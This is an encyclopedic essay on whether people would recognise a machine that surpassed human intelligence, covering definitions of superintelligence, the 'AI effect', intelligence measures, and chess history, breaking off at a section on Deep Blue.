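# Whether humans would recognise a machine that had surpassed their intelligence

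## What it would mean for a machine to surpass human intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people do by thinking. Writers on AI have long expected that such machines would one day do it better. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) trace the idea to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

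Whether people would recognise such a machine is a separate question from whether anyone can build it. There is reason to doubt that they would, because people have repeatedly stopped counting an achievement as intelligence once a machine managed it, and they usually measure machines against human performance. Some conclude that machines could overtake humanity without anyone noticing or admitting it.

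### Noticing, acknowledging and measuring

Recognition has three parts, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

*Noticing* is seeing that a system does better than people. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) gave a school arithmetic test to a group of children aged nine to twelve about five years ago. The children scored 60% and OpenAI's model scored 55%. In October 2026 Mint reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, and then several hundred other open problems. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2024, watched it miscount the r's in "strawberry", and never tried another might not notice this progress. She would gladly call a solver of open problems intelligent, but she hasn't looked at the newer results, though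 they are there for her to read.

*Acknowledging* is granting that the better performance counts as intelligence. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had completed with the company's model Claude. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in twenty hours of practice and that no machine can yet drive without limits, which made this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". LeCun had noticed the reported proof but was unwilling to grant that it showed superintelligence, and whether that was a failure depends on how good his reason was.

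*Measuring* means saying how much better the system is. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that two systems that score 99% on the same test may differ in ability, because the test may not separate high scorers. Even if everyone agreed that both systems beat the human score and that the test takes intelligence to pass, nobody could say how far ahead either system was.

### The two arguments

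The *historical argument* is about acknowledging. It has three premises.

1. Tests of intelligence lost their status when machines passed them.
2. The loss came from the observers, and not from new evidence about the tests or the machines.
3. The same kind of observer will judge the next case.

Therefore, when a machine does surpass human intelligence, people will probably deny it.

The claim that tests of intelligence have lost their status, a pattern known as the *AI effect*, has a fair amount of support. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recall that people once regarded memory and numerical calculation as defining hallmarks of human intelligence. They think the ease with which computers do these tasks shows that the tasks do not meaningfully test a machine's intelligence. On their reading, people learnt something about the tests. The same episode can therefore support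 the premise that tests lost their status and count against the premise that the observers alone were to blame. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which a list of abandoned tests, however long, does not establish.

The *measurement argument* is mainly about noticing and measuring.

1. To recognise that a machine is superior, people need a standard.
2. The standards people have are human performance and human judgement.
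3. Both give out above the human level.

Therefore people will not be able to recognise a machine that is well above them.

IQ is a small example of the worry about using human performance as a standard. An IQ score is by definition a person's standing relative to a larger group. Legg and Hutter note that this would suit machines poorly, since some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the whole distribution would move each time the technology improved. Human judgement has a different limit, because an examiner who cannot follow an answer cannot mark it on its merits.

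The premise of the measurement argument most open to challenge is that human performance and human judgement are the only standards. A chess player can see that he is in checkmate without understanding why his opponent's moves were good, because the rules determine the result and he needs only enough skill to read the board. Whether the measurement argument succeeds depends largely on how far this holds outside games.

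The two arguments also support each other less than they seem to. The historical argument draws on cases such as chess, in which everyone could see that the machine had won and some people then denied that winning took intelligence. Those cases are weak evidence about the ones that concern the measurement argument, in which nobody can see who has won.

### Better at what, and better than whom

Both arguments use the word "surpass" as if its meaning were plain. On the strictest reading, a machine surpasses people only when it does better at everything. Good's definition, which covers "all the intellectual activities", is this strict. Bostrom's is nearly as strict, though "virtually all" and "of interest" leave some room for exceptions. The strict reading makes it easy to deny that a machine has surpassed people, because one task at which people still do better is enough.

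Definitions also differ in which people they compare the machine with. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "a well-educated adult" and rules out a comparison with the pooled skills of all such adults. AGI, or *artificial general intelligence*, means roughly a system as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on one of Anthropic's newest models, uses most human experts as its standard, on most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. Good had the cleverest individual in mind. Bostrom, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, reserves the term "strong superintelligence" for a system vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity.

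These standards are far apart. In OpenAI's school arithmetic test, the model scored 55%, five points below the children who took it. The researchers said a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

A machine's abilities can be described by their depth, meaning how well it does a task, and their breadth, meaning how many tasks it does that well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits this distinction to a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues, which grades AI systems by level. The distinction helps describe a system, but it does not help much in deciding whether a person or a machine is more intelligent when the machine is far ahead on some tasks and far behind on others.

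The usual remedy is to average the scores, but a simple example shows the problem with this. In a test of three tasks, each scored out of 100, a person scores 60 on each and a machine scores 95, 90 and 20.

| Way of combining the scores | Person | Machine | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 60 | 68.3 | Machine |
| Average, third task counts double | 60 | 56.3 | Person |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 60 | 55.5 | Person |
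| Lowest of the three scores | 60 | 20 | Person |

The person and the machine are the same in every row. If the third task carries a share $w$ of the total weight, and the other two split the rest evenly, the machine's average is $92.5 - 72.5w$, which drops below 60 once $w$ passes about 0.45. A tester can also double a weight without meaning to. If the third task is vision, a tester who lists "recognising objects" and "following movement" as separate tasks, and weights every task equally, counts vision twice.

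The choice of weights decides the outcome only when each side leads on at least one task. If the machine's third score rose from 20 to 61, it would lead on every task, and therefore under every weighting.

### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that humans and machines will each remain better at some things, and that the search for the right way to weight these abilities is hopeless. They criticise what they call the *linear model* of intelligence, which places all intelligent beings roughly in a line, with narrow AI (such as a chess program) below people, AGI level with them and superintelligence above.

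They object to "human level" as a mark on that line for three reasons. First, it shifts, because people revise it when machines reach it. Second, it is vague, for the reason the table illustrates. Suppose someone sorted all of cognition into types of task, weighted them, tested a system on every one and combined the results by some elaborate rule. One such scheme, Model X, might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gave a very different answer. Third, the mark is arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so it is unclear why people are the standard and not apes.

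Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single real capacity underlies performance everywhere. Finding one would let a defender of the line answer all three complaints. Seeing objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take very complex processing, but it is far from clear that they belong to one ability. IQ tests are weak evidence for one, because language models (the systems behind chatbots) already score above the human average on them, and hardly anyone takes this to show that the models can cope with the range of situations a person can. At best, puzzle-solving goes along with some wider ability in one species, humans.

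One account treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, rather than as a position on a single scale. Intelligence is more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. People do well only within a limited range. They cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of their plans would fail at once in the deep sea.

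This leads to the distinction in their title. *Familiar intelligence* resembles the typical human kind, either in what it does or in how it does it. *Strange intelligence* departs from the human pattern by combining superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and sometimes superhuman insight with bizarre errors in a single domain. Strangeness comes in degrees. An octopus, for example, is stranger than a dog. They expect AI to be stranger than either animal, because it has no evolutionary history, no body to feed and an architecture unlike that of any brain.

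The strongest AI systems of late 2026 have uneven abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on elementary problems that people find easy. The best five models got 96% to 98% right in a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

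Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image classifiers, programs that label pictures, to consider how much a strange error should count against a machine. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person sees a difference, yet the program gives it an absurd label. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 indicated that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors with optical illusions, which nobody cites as evidence that people lack general intelligence. In the dispute between Musk and LeCun, this means that neither trouble with driving by itself nor one proof, however great, settles whether a system has outstanding general intelligence.

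Their view has a modest consequence and a radical one for the question of recognition. The modest consequence is that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will fail to appreciate what it is doing. They credit the philosopher Susan Schneider with a related warning. Anyone who waits for a humanlike machine as the sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard, because a machine could go far beyond people in many respects without ever passing through a humanlike stage.

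As long as humans and the machine each lead in some abilities, the question of whether the machine has surpassed humans overall may have no answer. People's inability to answer it would then not be a failure of recognition. This possibility undercuts the measurement argument, which assumes there is a fact about superiority that people lack the means to detect.

The radical claim depends on abilities being only loosely connected. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge this, noting that a single number loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this is not true of AI, because a model may do very well on one problem and fail on a very similar one. But Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found many AI capabilities correlate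 highly with the amount of computation used in training. If they are right, one number may rank AI systems against each other fairly well. It would still not rank a machine against a person, because their strengths and weaknesses are different.

Their forecast is less well supported. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. But a pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, and no person reliably beats it at any long multiplication. Different architectures give good reason to expect different errors, but no guarantee that people will stay ahead at anything they care about. If people do not stay ahead at anything, the machine leads on every task and the problem of weights disappears.

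### A scale without people on it

Legg and Hutter had tried to build a scale that would not depend on people at all. They start from an informal definition close to the one that Chilson and Schwitzgebel use: intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes in observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is whatever supplies the observations and rewards. They then turn the definition into a formula for the *universal intelligence* of an agent $\pi$:

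$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$. It stands for success at whatever goal the environment sets. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to 1 at most.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it. The technical name is *Kolmogorov complexity*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it.
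- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit halves it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program a weight of about one in a million.
- $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate, and the sum runs over every one of them.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter argue that ordinary intelligence tests already reward following this rule. For example, a sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but no examiner would accept that answer.

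The formula gives sensible results in simple cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher, since it can exploit some regularity in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, scores highest.

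So a standard of intelligence need not mention people, and the premise that human performance and human judgement are the only standards is false as a claim about definitions. It is more plausible as a claim about practice, because no program can compute $K$ in general, and so nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

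The weights are also a problem here because the length of the shortest program depends on which computer, or *reference machine*, it has to run on. Changing the reference machine can alter each weight by at most a constant factor, but even a factor of two can matter. In the example with three tasks, doubling one weight reversed the order, and a weight doubles when the shortest program is one bit shorter. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines are simple, and they say no elegant solution exists yet.

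*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to reject it is that the simplest environments contribute by far the most to the sum $\Upsilon$, while a hospital or a court of law would take a very long program to describe and so would count for little. An agent could therefore build up a large lead on $\Upsilon$ in toy worlds that nobody cares about.

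For recognition, the main problem with this scale is that nobody knows where people would fall on it. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in very simple environments but find it hard to say more, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might be close behind people. Leaving people out of the scale avoids bias towards them, but until someone finds a way to place them on it, nobody can use it to tell when a machine has overtaken them.

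### A scale that stops at the human level

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on human mental abilities. They complain that AGI has been a "constantly moving goalpost", so they propose a fixed definition, a system with at least the breadth and depth of mental skill of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on which human test results rise and fall together. The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points and divided into narrower abilities with their own tasks. Long-term memory storage, for example, gives 4 points for linking unrelated pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall.

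| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

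These figures describe two models that newer ones have since replaced. The scores are interesting for how uneven they are, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets 9 points for its speed, and he asks whether something that retains nothing from one session to the next can count as generally intelligent. GPT-5's overall score depends on how the abilities are combined. Counting memory storage twice lowers it to about 52%, while counting mathematics twice instead raises it to about 61%. Multiplying the ten scores together, on the theory that a mind needs all of its parts, gives zero.

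Hendrycks and colleagues say the weights behind their overall score are one of many possible configurations. They also warn that the total could mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. This is sound advice, but it means the total alone cannot show whether a machine or a human is ahead.

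Human tests may also not work on machines at all. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that has been thoroughly validated on people. The dog scores nothing, partly because it cannot read, but nobody should conclude that it has no intelligence. Human tests can also overestimate intelligence. *Jagged Intelligence* observes that they assume the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that testers can reword items or write new ones.

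Even if all these repairs succeeded, the score could not exceed 100%. GPT-5 already scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics in 2025, on material ranging from arithmetic to calculus. The OpenAI model that, by Mint's account, has solved hundreds of open problems could score no higher. An ability with no human counterpart would add nothing to the score, because it is not on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence, in words close to Bostrom's, but attach no score to it.

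## Why a machine's success stops counting as intelligence

In a clear case of the *AI effect*, people who thought a task required intelligence stop thinking so after a machine does it.

Writers also use the term "AI effect" for two other changes. A person may still think that long division shows intelligence in a child but deny that it does in a calculator, because the calculator gets its answer differently. Engineers may also stop calling a program "AI" once it becomes routine, without forming any opinion about intelligence. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) defines the effect as denying AI's intelligence "even when it exhibits intelligent behaviour". Every instance is then a mistake by definition, although the historical argument has to prove that it is one.

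### Turing on the observer

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, described the effect before it had a name. He ended his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* with a section on intelligence as an "emotional concept". He wrote that how intelligent people consider something to be depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties.

Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, argues that Turing meant something more exact by "emotional" than prejudice. She reads him as holding that intelligence is *response-dependent*, which means that whether a thing has it depends partly on how observers respond to the thing. Some philosophers treat colour and beauty this way. On their view, an object is red only if it would look red to normal people in normal conditions, and a description of light waves alone leaves that out. A ripe tomato stays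 red in a dark cellar because it would look red in daylight. People are not free to decide as they like, since only normal responses count and the thing's own properties matter too. On Proudfoot's reading, Turing therefore thought that intelligence was real.

It is hard to say which conditions are normal for judging a machine's intelligence. Suppose an engineer explains to an observer how a program works, and she stops finding it intelligent. If normal conditions include knowing the method, she has corrected a mistake, and the program was never intelligent. If they don't, her first impression was accurate, and she formed the second under abnormal conditions.

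Turing returned to the effect of explanation in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing suggested that a machine could spot an analogy, such as the likeness between a double negative and crossing a road twice, by using the same parts for both. He admitted that he had left a great deal to the imagination. He said a longer explanation might have convinced his listeners that a machine could do this, but they would probably have answered that they wouldn't call it thinking.

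Turing added that as soon as people see the causes at work in a brain, they regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work". This tempted him to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". By that definition, building a thinking machine would mean building one that did interesting things without anyone quite understanding how.

Jefferson took this as a remark about how little anyone knew of the brain's wiring. Turing said it wasn't, because he and his colleagues knew the wiring of their own machine and it still sometimes did something weird that they hadn't expected. They could have predicted it in principle, but this was usually too much trouble.

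Newman agreed that people were disappointed to learn that a computer only adds and multiplies, and uses the results to decide what to add and multiply next. He thought that their natural comment, "That's not thinking", begged the question. He compared it to looking through binoculars at the pictures on the walls of Ravenna's ancient churches, which are still pictures even though they turn out to be little coloured stones with cement in between. Turing's test, as Newman and colleagues discussed it, ruled out this kind of complaint by requiring the judges to score the answers without examining or criticising the method.

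Newman also saw why writing a program to meet a specific challenge may convince nobody. Jefferson doubted that a machine could object to the program it had been given. Newman could easily have written a routine that printed such an objection, but he expected Jefferson to call it a childish trick. A program written to pass one particular test does look like a trick, and sometimes is one, so the tester asks for something else.

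### Tesler's saying

The best-known statement of the AI effect is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Douglas Hofstadter made it famous in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he called it a theorem of the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler writes in his *CV* that he actually said, around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

Hofstadter's version is about the name of a research field, and solved problems can drop out of a field without anyone changing their mind about intelligence, whereas Tesler's own version is about intelligence itself. Tesler explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so for them whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

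Taken as a definition, Tesler's saying has an odd result. Let $H$ be the set of things that people can do by thinking, and let $M_t$ be the set of things that machines have done by time $t$. The things that count as human intelligence at time $t$ are then

$$I_t = H \setminus M_t,$$

which means everything in $H$ that is not in $M_t$. As machines do more, this set shrinks. No machine can ever show intelligence, because doing a thing removes it from the set. Once machines can do everything in $H$, the set is empty and people have no intelligence either. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a person who had followed the rule until then would have to drop it or find something new to put into $H$.

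Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, gave both versions in *Machines Who Think*. In a passage that Krašovec quotes, she wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "a chorus of critics" said that it wasn't thinking. Elsewhere in the book she described an "odd paradox" in which other disciplines take over AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks said something closer to Turing's remark, that people call a system "just computation" once they understand it.

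Krašovec finds it suspicious that people deny a task takes real intelligence only after a machine has succeeded at it, never beforehand. But people have little reason to discuss whether a task takes intelligence until a machine does it. The critics McCorduck describes may also never have thought checkers a good test, while the people who proposed it may have been satisfied with the result. If different people speak before and after, it can look as if people have changed their minds when nobody has. Good evidence for the AI effect would compare the views of the same people, or of comparable groups, before and after a machine's success.

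### Three possible causes

The remarks of Turing, Hofstadter and Tesler suggest different causes for the AI effect, and these would leave different traces.

| Cause | What happens | What one would expect to see | Are the observers at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | People learn how the machine does the task | People who know the method are the harshest judges, and machines that nobody understands keep their standing | Not necessarily, since they have learnt something |
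| Absorption | The method becomes part of ordinary software | The label "AI" fades with routine use, and nobody argues about it | No, since they have only changed a name |
| Protection | The machine's success threatens people's sense that they are special | Denial is strongest among those who most value human uniqueness, whatever the method | Yes, unless they also have a good reason |

The historical argument blames the observers, so it needs protection to be the main cause.

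Modern AI systems are a good test of *understanding* because their makers train them on data instead of writing out rules, and cannot follow most of what happens inside. If ignorance of the causes preserved the appearance of thought, these systems should still seem to think, yet critics often dismiss them as "just statistics". A rough idea of how a system works may be enough to spoil the impression. But people also have a rough idea of how brains work, and as Krašovec points out, it would be strange to deny that a person is intelligent because her thinking is only neurons firing. Turing's remark was itself about brains. Anyone who counts a known mechanism against machines but not against people must have some further reason.

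*Absorption* fits the history of the label "AI" fairly well. Speech recognition and reading printed text were once central problems in AI, and people came to treat both as standard engineering. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, observed that successful ideas from AI often grow into separate disciplines. Researchers had another motive for dropping the label during the AI winters, when the field had a bad reputation. Companies now like to advertise with the label, and chatbots are still called AI even though they have become routine. Use of the label therefore seems to depend on people's interests at least as much as on the state of the technology, so its history is weak evidence about what anyone thinks intelligence is.

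Familiarity may do more to keep people from noticing what machines can do. A person who dictates messages to her phone every day has little reason to remember that machines once couldn't take dictation.

Turing himself suspected *protection*, as Proudfoot shows from several of his papers. In 1948 he listed, among objections he called "purely emotional", an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals. In 1951 he described people's worry that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than they do, "and then where should we be?" In 1947 he predicted that even the mathematicians who worked with the early computers might resist, protecting their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish". He saw no point in refuting such objections and suggested consolation for people who need to believe that humans are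 superior.

Protection is a tempting explanation but hard to establish, because anyone can accuse an opponent of wanting to feel special. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accused the philosopher John Searle, a critic of claims that machines understand, of a bias towards biology. The philosopher John Lucas, who used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that no computer can match the human mind, complained that many replies to his argument lacked courtesy or caution. Turing had considered the same mathematical argument in 1948 and 1950 and did not call it irrational. Someone who wants to feel special may still raise a correct objection. To show that protection causes the AI effect, researchers therefore need evidence of people's motives that doesn't depend on whether those people's conclusions are wrong.

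### Denying intelligence in order to deny awareness

Krašovec proposes another cause, which he also uses to explain the opposite error, the tendency to credit simple programs with minds. This tendency is called the *ELIZA effect*, after a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA could hold a simple conversation like a psychotherapist, using a few crude responses that Weizenbaum had written in advance. Users grew attached to it and imagined that it had feelings, and in 1976 Weizenbaum published a book against this tendency.

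Krašovec traces both errors to the habit of judging every intelligence by how one's own feels from the inside. He borrows a theory from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who holds that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. The model leaves out the physical processing, so people experience their intelligence as an immaterial presence in the head and find it hard to conceive of intelligence without that presence.

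1. People automatically treat the things they deal with as aware, as an audience does with puppets.
2. This is harmless while they are certain that the thing has no intelligence, because they know that its awareness is only pretend.
3. When a machine behaves intelligently, the pretence is harder to control. If the machine is intelligent, they feel, it must also be aware.
4. They are quite sure that it isn't aware.
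5. They conclude that it isn't intelligent.

The conclusion follows if intelligence requires awareness, but Krašovec rejects that assumption. He defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions that suit an environment one can sense, a definition that does not include awareness.

Some critics do reason this way. Meredith Broussard, whom Krašovec quotes, calls a program unintelligent because it lacks consciousness. Jefferson similarly complained in the 1952 broadcast that machines had no emotions and showed no delight at having done something new.

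The dates fit the theory less well. Krašovec thinks the ELIZA effect was common and the AI effect fairly rare while programs were weak, and that this reversed when deep learning, the training method behind today's systems, produced real intelligence. But Newman was answering the comment "That's not thinking" in 1952, and Tesler was joking about the pattern by about 1970. Krašovec also says early AI was unintelligent because it only applied preset rules. If he is right, the people who denied that those programs were intelligent were correct and had no real machine intelligence to explain away, so his theory doesn't account for their denials.

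Krašovec argues from what critics have published and reports no experiment, although one would be easy to design. Researchers could persuade half of their participants that a thing can be intelligent without being aware, then ask everyone to rate the same machine's intelligence. If he is right, the persuaded half should rate it higher than the others do. If people deny a machine's intelligence mainly to protect their own standing, the persuasion should make little difference, because the machine would threaten that standing just as much.

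The ELIZA effect complicates the historical argument because it shows that some people overestimate machines. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, while critics looking at the same model scorned him. Musk and LeCun disagreed in much the same way about the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such disputes make it hard to predict from the habits of one group of critics that people in general would deny a machine's intelligence.

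### What the experiments found

In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Santoro and Monin tested whether news about AI changes people's idea of what is essentially human. They use "AI effect" in their own sense, to mean that people who hear about advances in AI come to rate the traits machines lack as more essential to being human.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study in which researchers listed 20 traits. They thought people shared ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language, remembering things and recognising faces. They thought the other ten were distinctive to humans, including having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having relationships. The researchers asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each trait. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared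 traits and large for the distinctive ones.

Santoro and Monin ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, all before ChatGPT made language models widely known. In the main experiment, half of the roughly 800 participants read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential various traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave distinctively human traits higher ratings. Another experiment found the same result when participants were simply told that AI was improving.

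They had also predicted that people who read about advances in AI would see the traits humans share with machines, such as logic and language, as less essential to being human, but this did not happen.

This result fits badly with Tesler's saying, which is about people who keep humans special by narrowing the meaning of "intelligence". The participants seem instead to have kept humans special by giving more weight to traits that have little to do with intelligence. Someone who does this can accept that a machine is intelligent and still think love matters more. But the researchers asked what is essential to being human, and didn't ask whether logic is a mark of intelligence or whether the machines were intelligent. If they had been asked, participants might also have said the machines weren't intelligent.

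Santoro and Monin suspected that people felt threatened. They drew on social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with other groups, and thought AI might have become a rival group. But a contrast can change people's ratings without any threat. For example, someone who has just read about motorcycles will probably rate pedals as more essential to a bicycle than someone who has just read about trees. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure how threatened each participant felt, or find a comparison that brings out the same differences without posing a threat.

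People have treated animals in a similar way. Monin told Simmons that when humans compared themselves with animals, they pointed to language, reason and logic as their defining traits. The respondents in his survey thought that AI came close to humans on language and logic. When people compare themselves with AI, the traits they stress include having desires, feeling happy and having relationships, and many pet owners would say that a dog has all of these. So the traits that people call distinctive depend on what they are comparing themselves with, as one would expect whether they are protecting their distinctiveness or simply describing a contrast. Tesler had already extended his saying to animals, because the people he describes also refuse to count animals' abilities as intelligence. Krašovec's theory does not explain that case, because few people doubt that a dog is aware, so they have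 no need to deny its intelligence in order to deny its awareness.

The age of the experiments also matters, because people who talk to chatbots every day may no longer think of humour or personality as something machines lack. Anyone who repeated the study would have to sort the traits again, and the new study could be a better test. If humour moved to the shared list and people then rated it as less essential than they used to, the result would be closer to what Tesler described. Santoro and Monin wonder whether regular users still feel threatened by advances in AI.

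*Defending humankind* (2023) reports four other experiments, with 1,708 participants in total, on how much credit people give to a machine's work. For at least one, the researchers registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Participants liked the same artwork less, and found it less creative and less awe-inspiring, when it was labelled as made by AI rather than by a human. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

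Since the artwork was the same, the label must have made the difference, and a label tells people nothing new about how an image generator works. People can therefore withhold credit from a machine without having learnt its method, which counts against understanding as the only cause of the AI effect. The effect was stronger among people who believe in human creativity, as we would expect if they were protecting that belief. But a person who sincerely believes that only humans can create is being consistent when she calls a machine's picture uncreative, and she may not feel threatened. People also care who made a picture for ordinary reasons, as the low price of a good forgery shows. The systems are now several years old, and the participants were judging only their art, which someone can like less without denying that its maker is intelligent.

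In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants either that AI was advancing or that AI had made a particular work. The results therefore concern whether people acknowledge what machines can do, and leave open whether people would notice an advance that nobody announced. They also suggest that judges may mark entries down when they know a machine made them, so a fair comparison has to hide which entries came from a machine.

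## What was said about chess and Go before and after the machines won

Chess and Go are good places to look for people who changed their minds about what takes intelligence, because several prominent people said what they expected years before a machine won, and nobody disputed the score afterwards.

### What people expected of a chess champion

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory, predicted both a machine that played chess well and the dispute over whether it was thinking. He admitted that a chess program might have no practical importance, but hoped it would serve as a "wedge" into larger problems, such as translation and logical deduction. He chose chess partly because people generally believed that good play took thinking. A machine that played well, he wrote, would force people either to admit that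 mechanised thinking is possible or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'", though he didn't say which response would be right.

Herbert Simon helped write an early chess program called NSS. In 1957, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he said that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought little of NSS and pointed out that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten it. Many researchers took his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* to mean that no computer would ever play good chess. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) reports his answer that he had only listed what computers couldn't do at that stage, and "when I said it, it was true". The AI researcher Seymour Papert wrote a long reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he said it was no concern of his whether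 Dreyfus believed that machines would play chess. He was bothered that so many people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions, without caring how good the arguments were.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, both said what else a machine chess champion would have to be able to do. In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books and write the best plays, and that this was impossible. Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007) reports that Kasparov said, for a book of forecasts published in 1996, that no computer would win before 2010, or "maybe never".

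Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, quotes Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Some programs might beat anyone at chess, Hofstadter thought, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. If asked for a game, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

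### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Critics dismissed Deep Blue mainly because of its method, which goes back to Shannon's paper.

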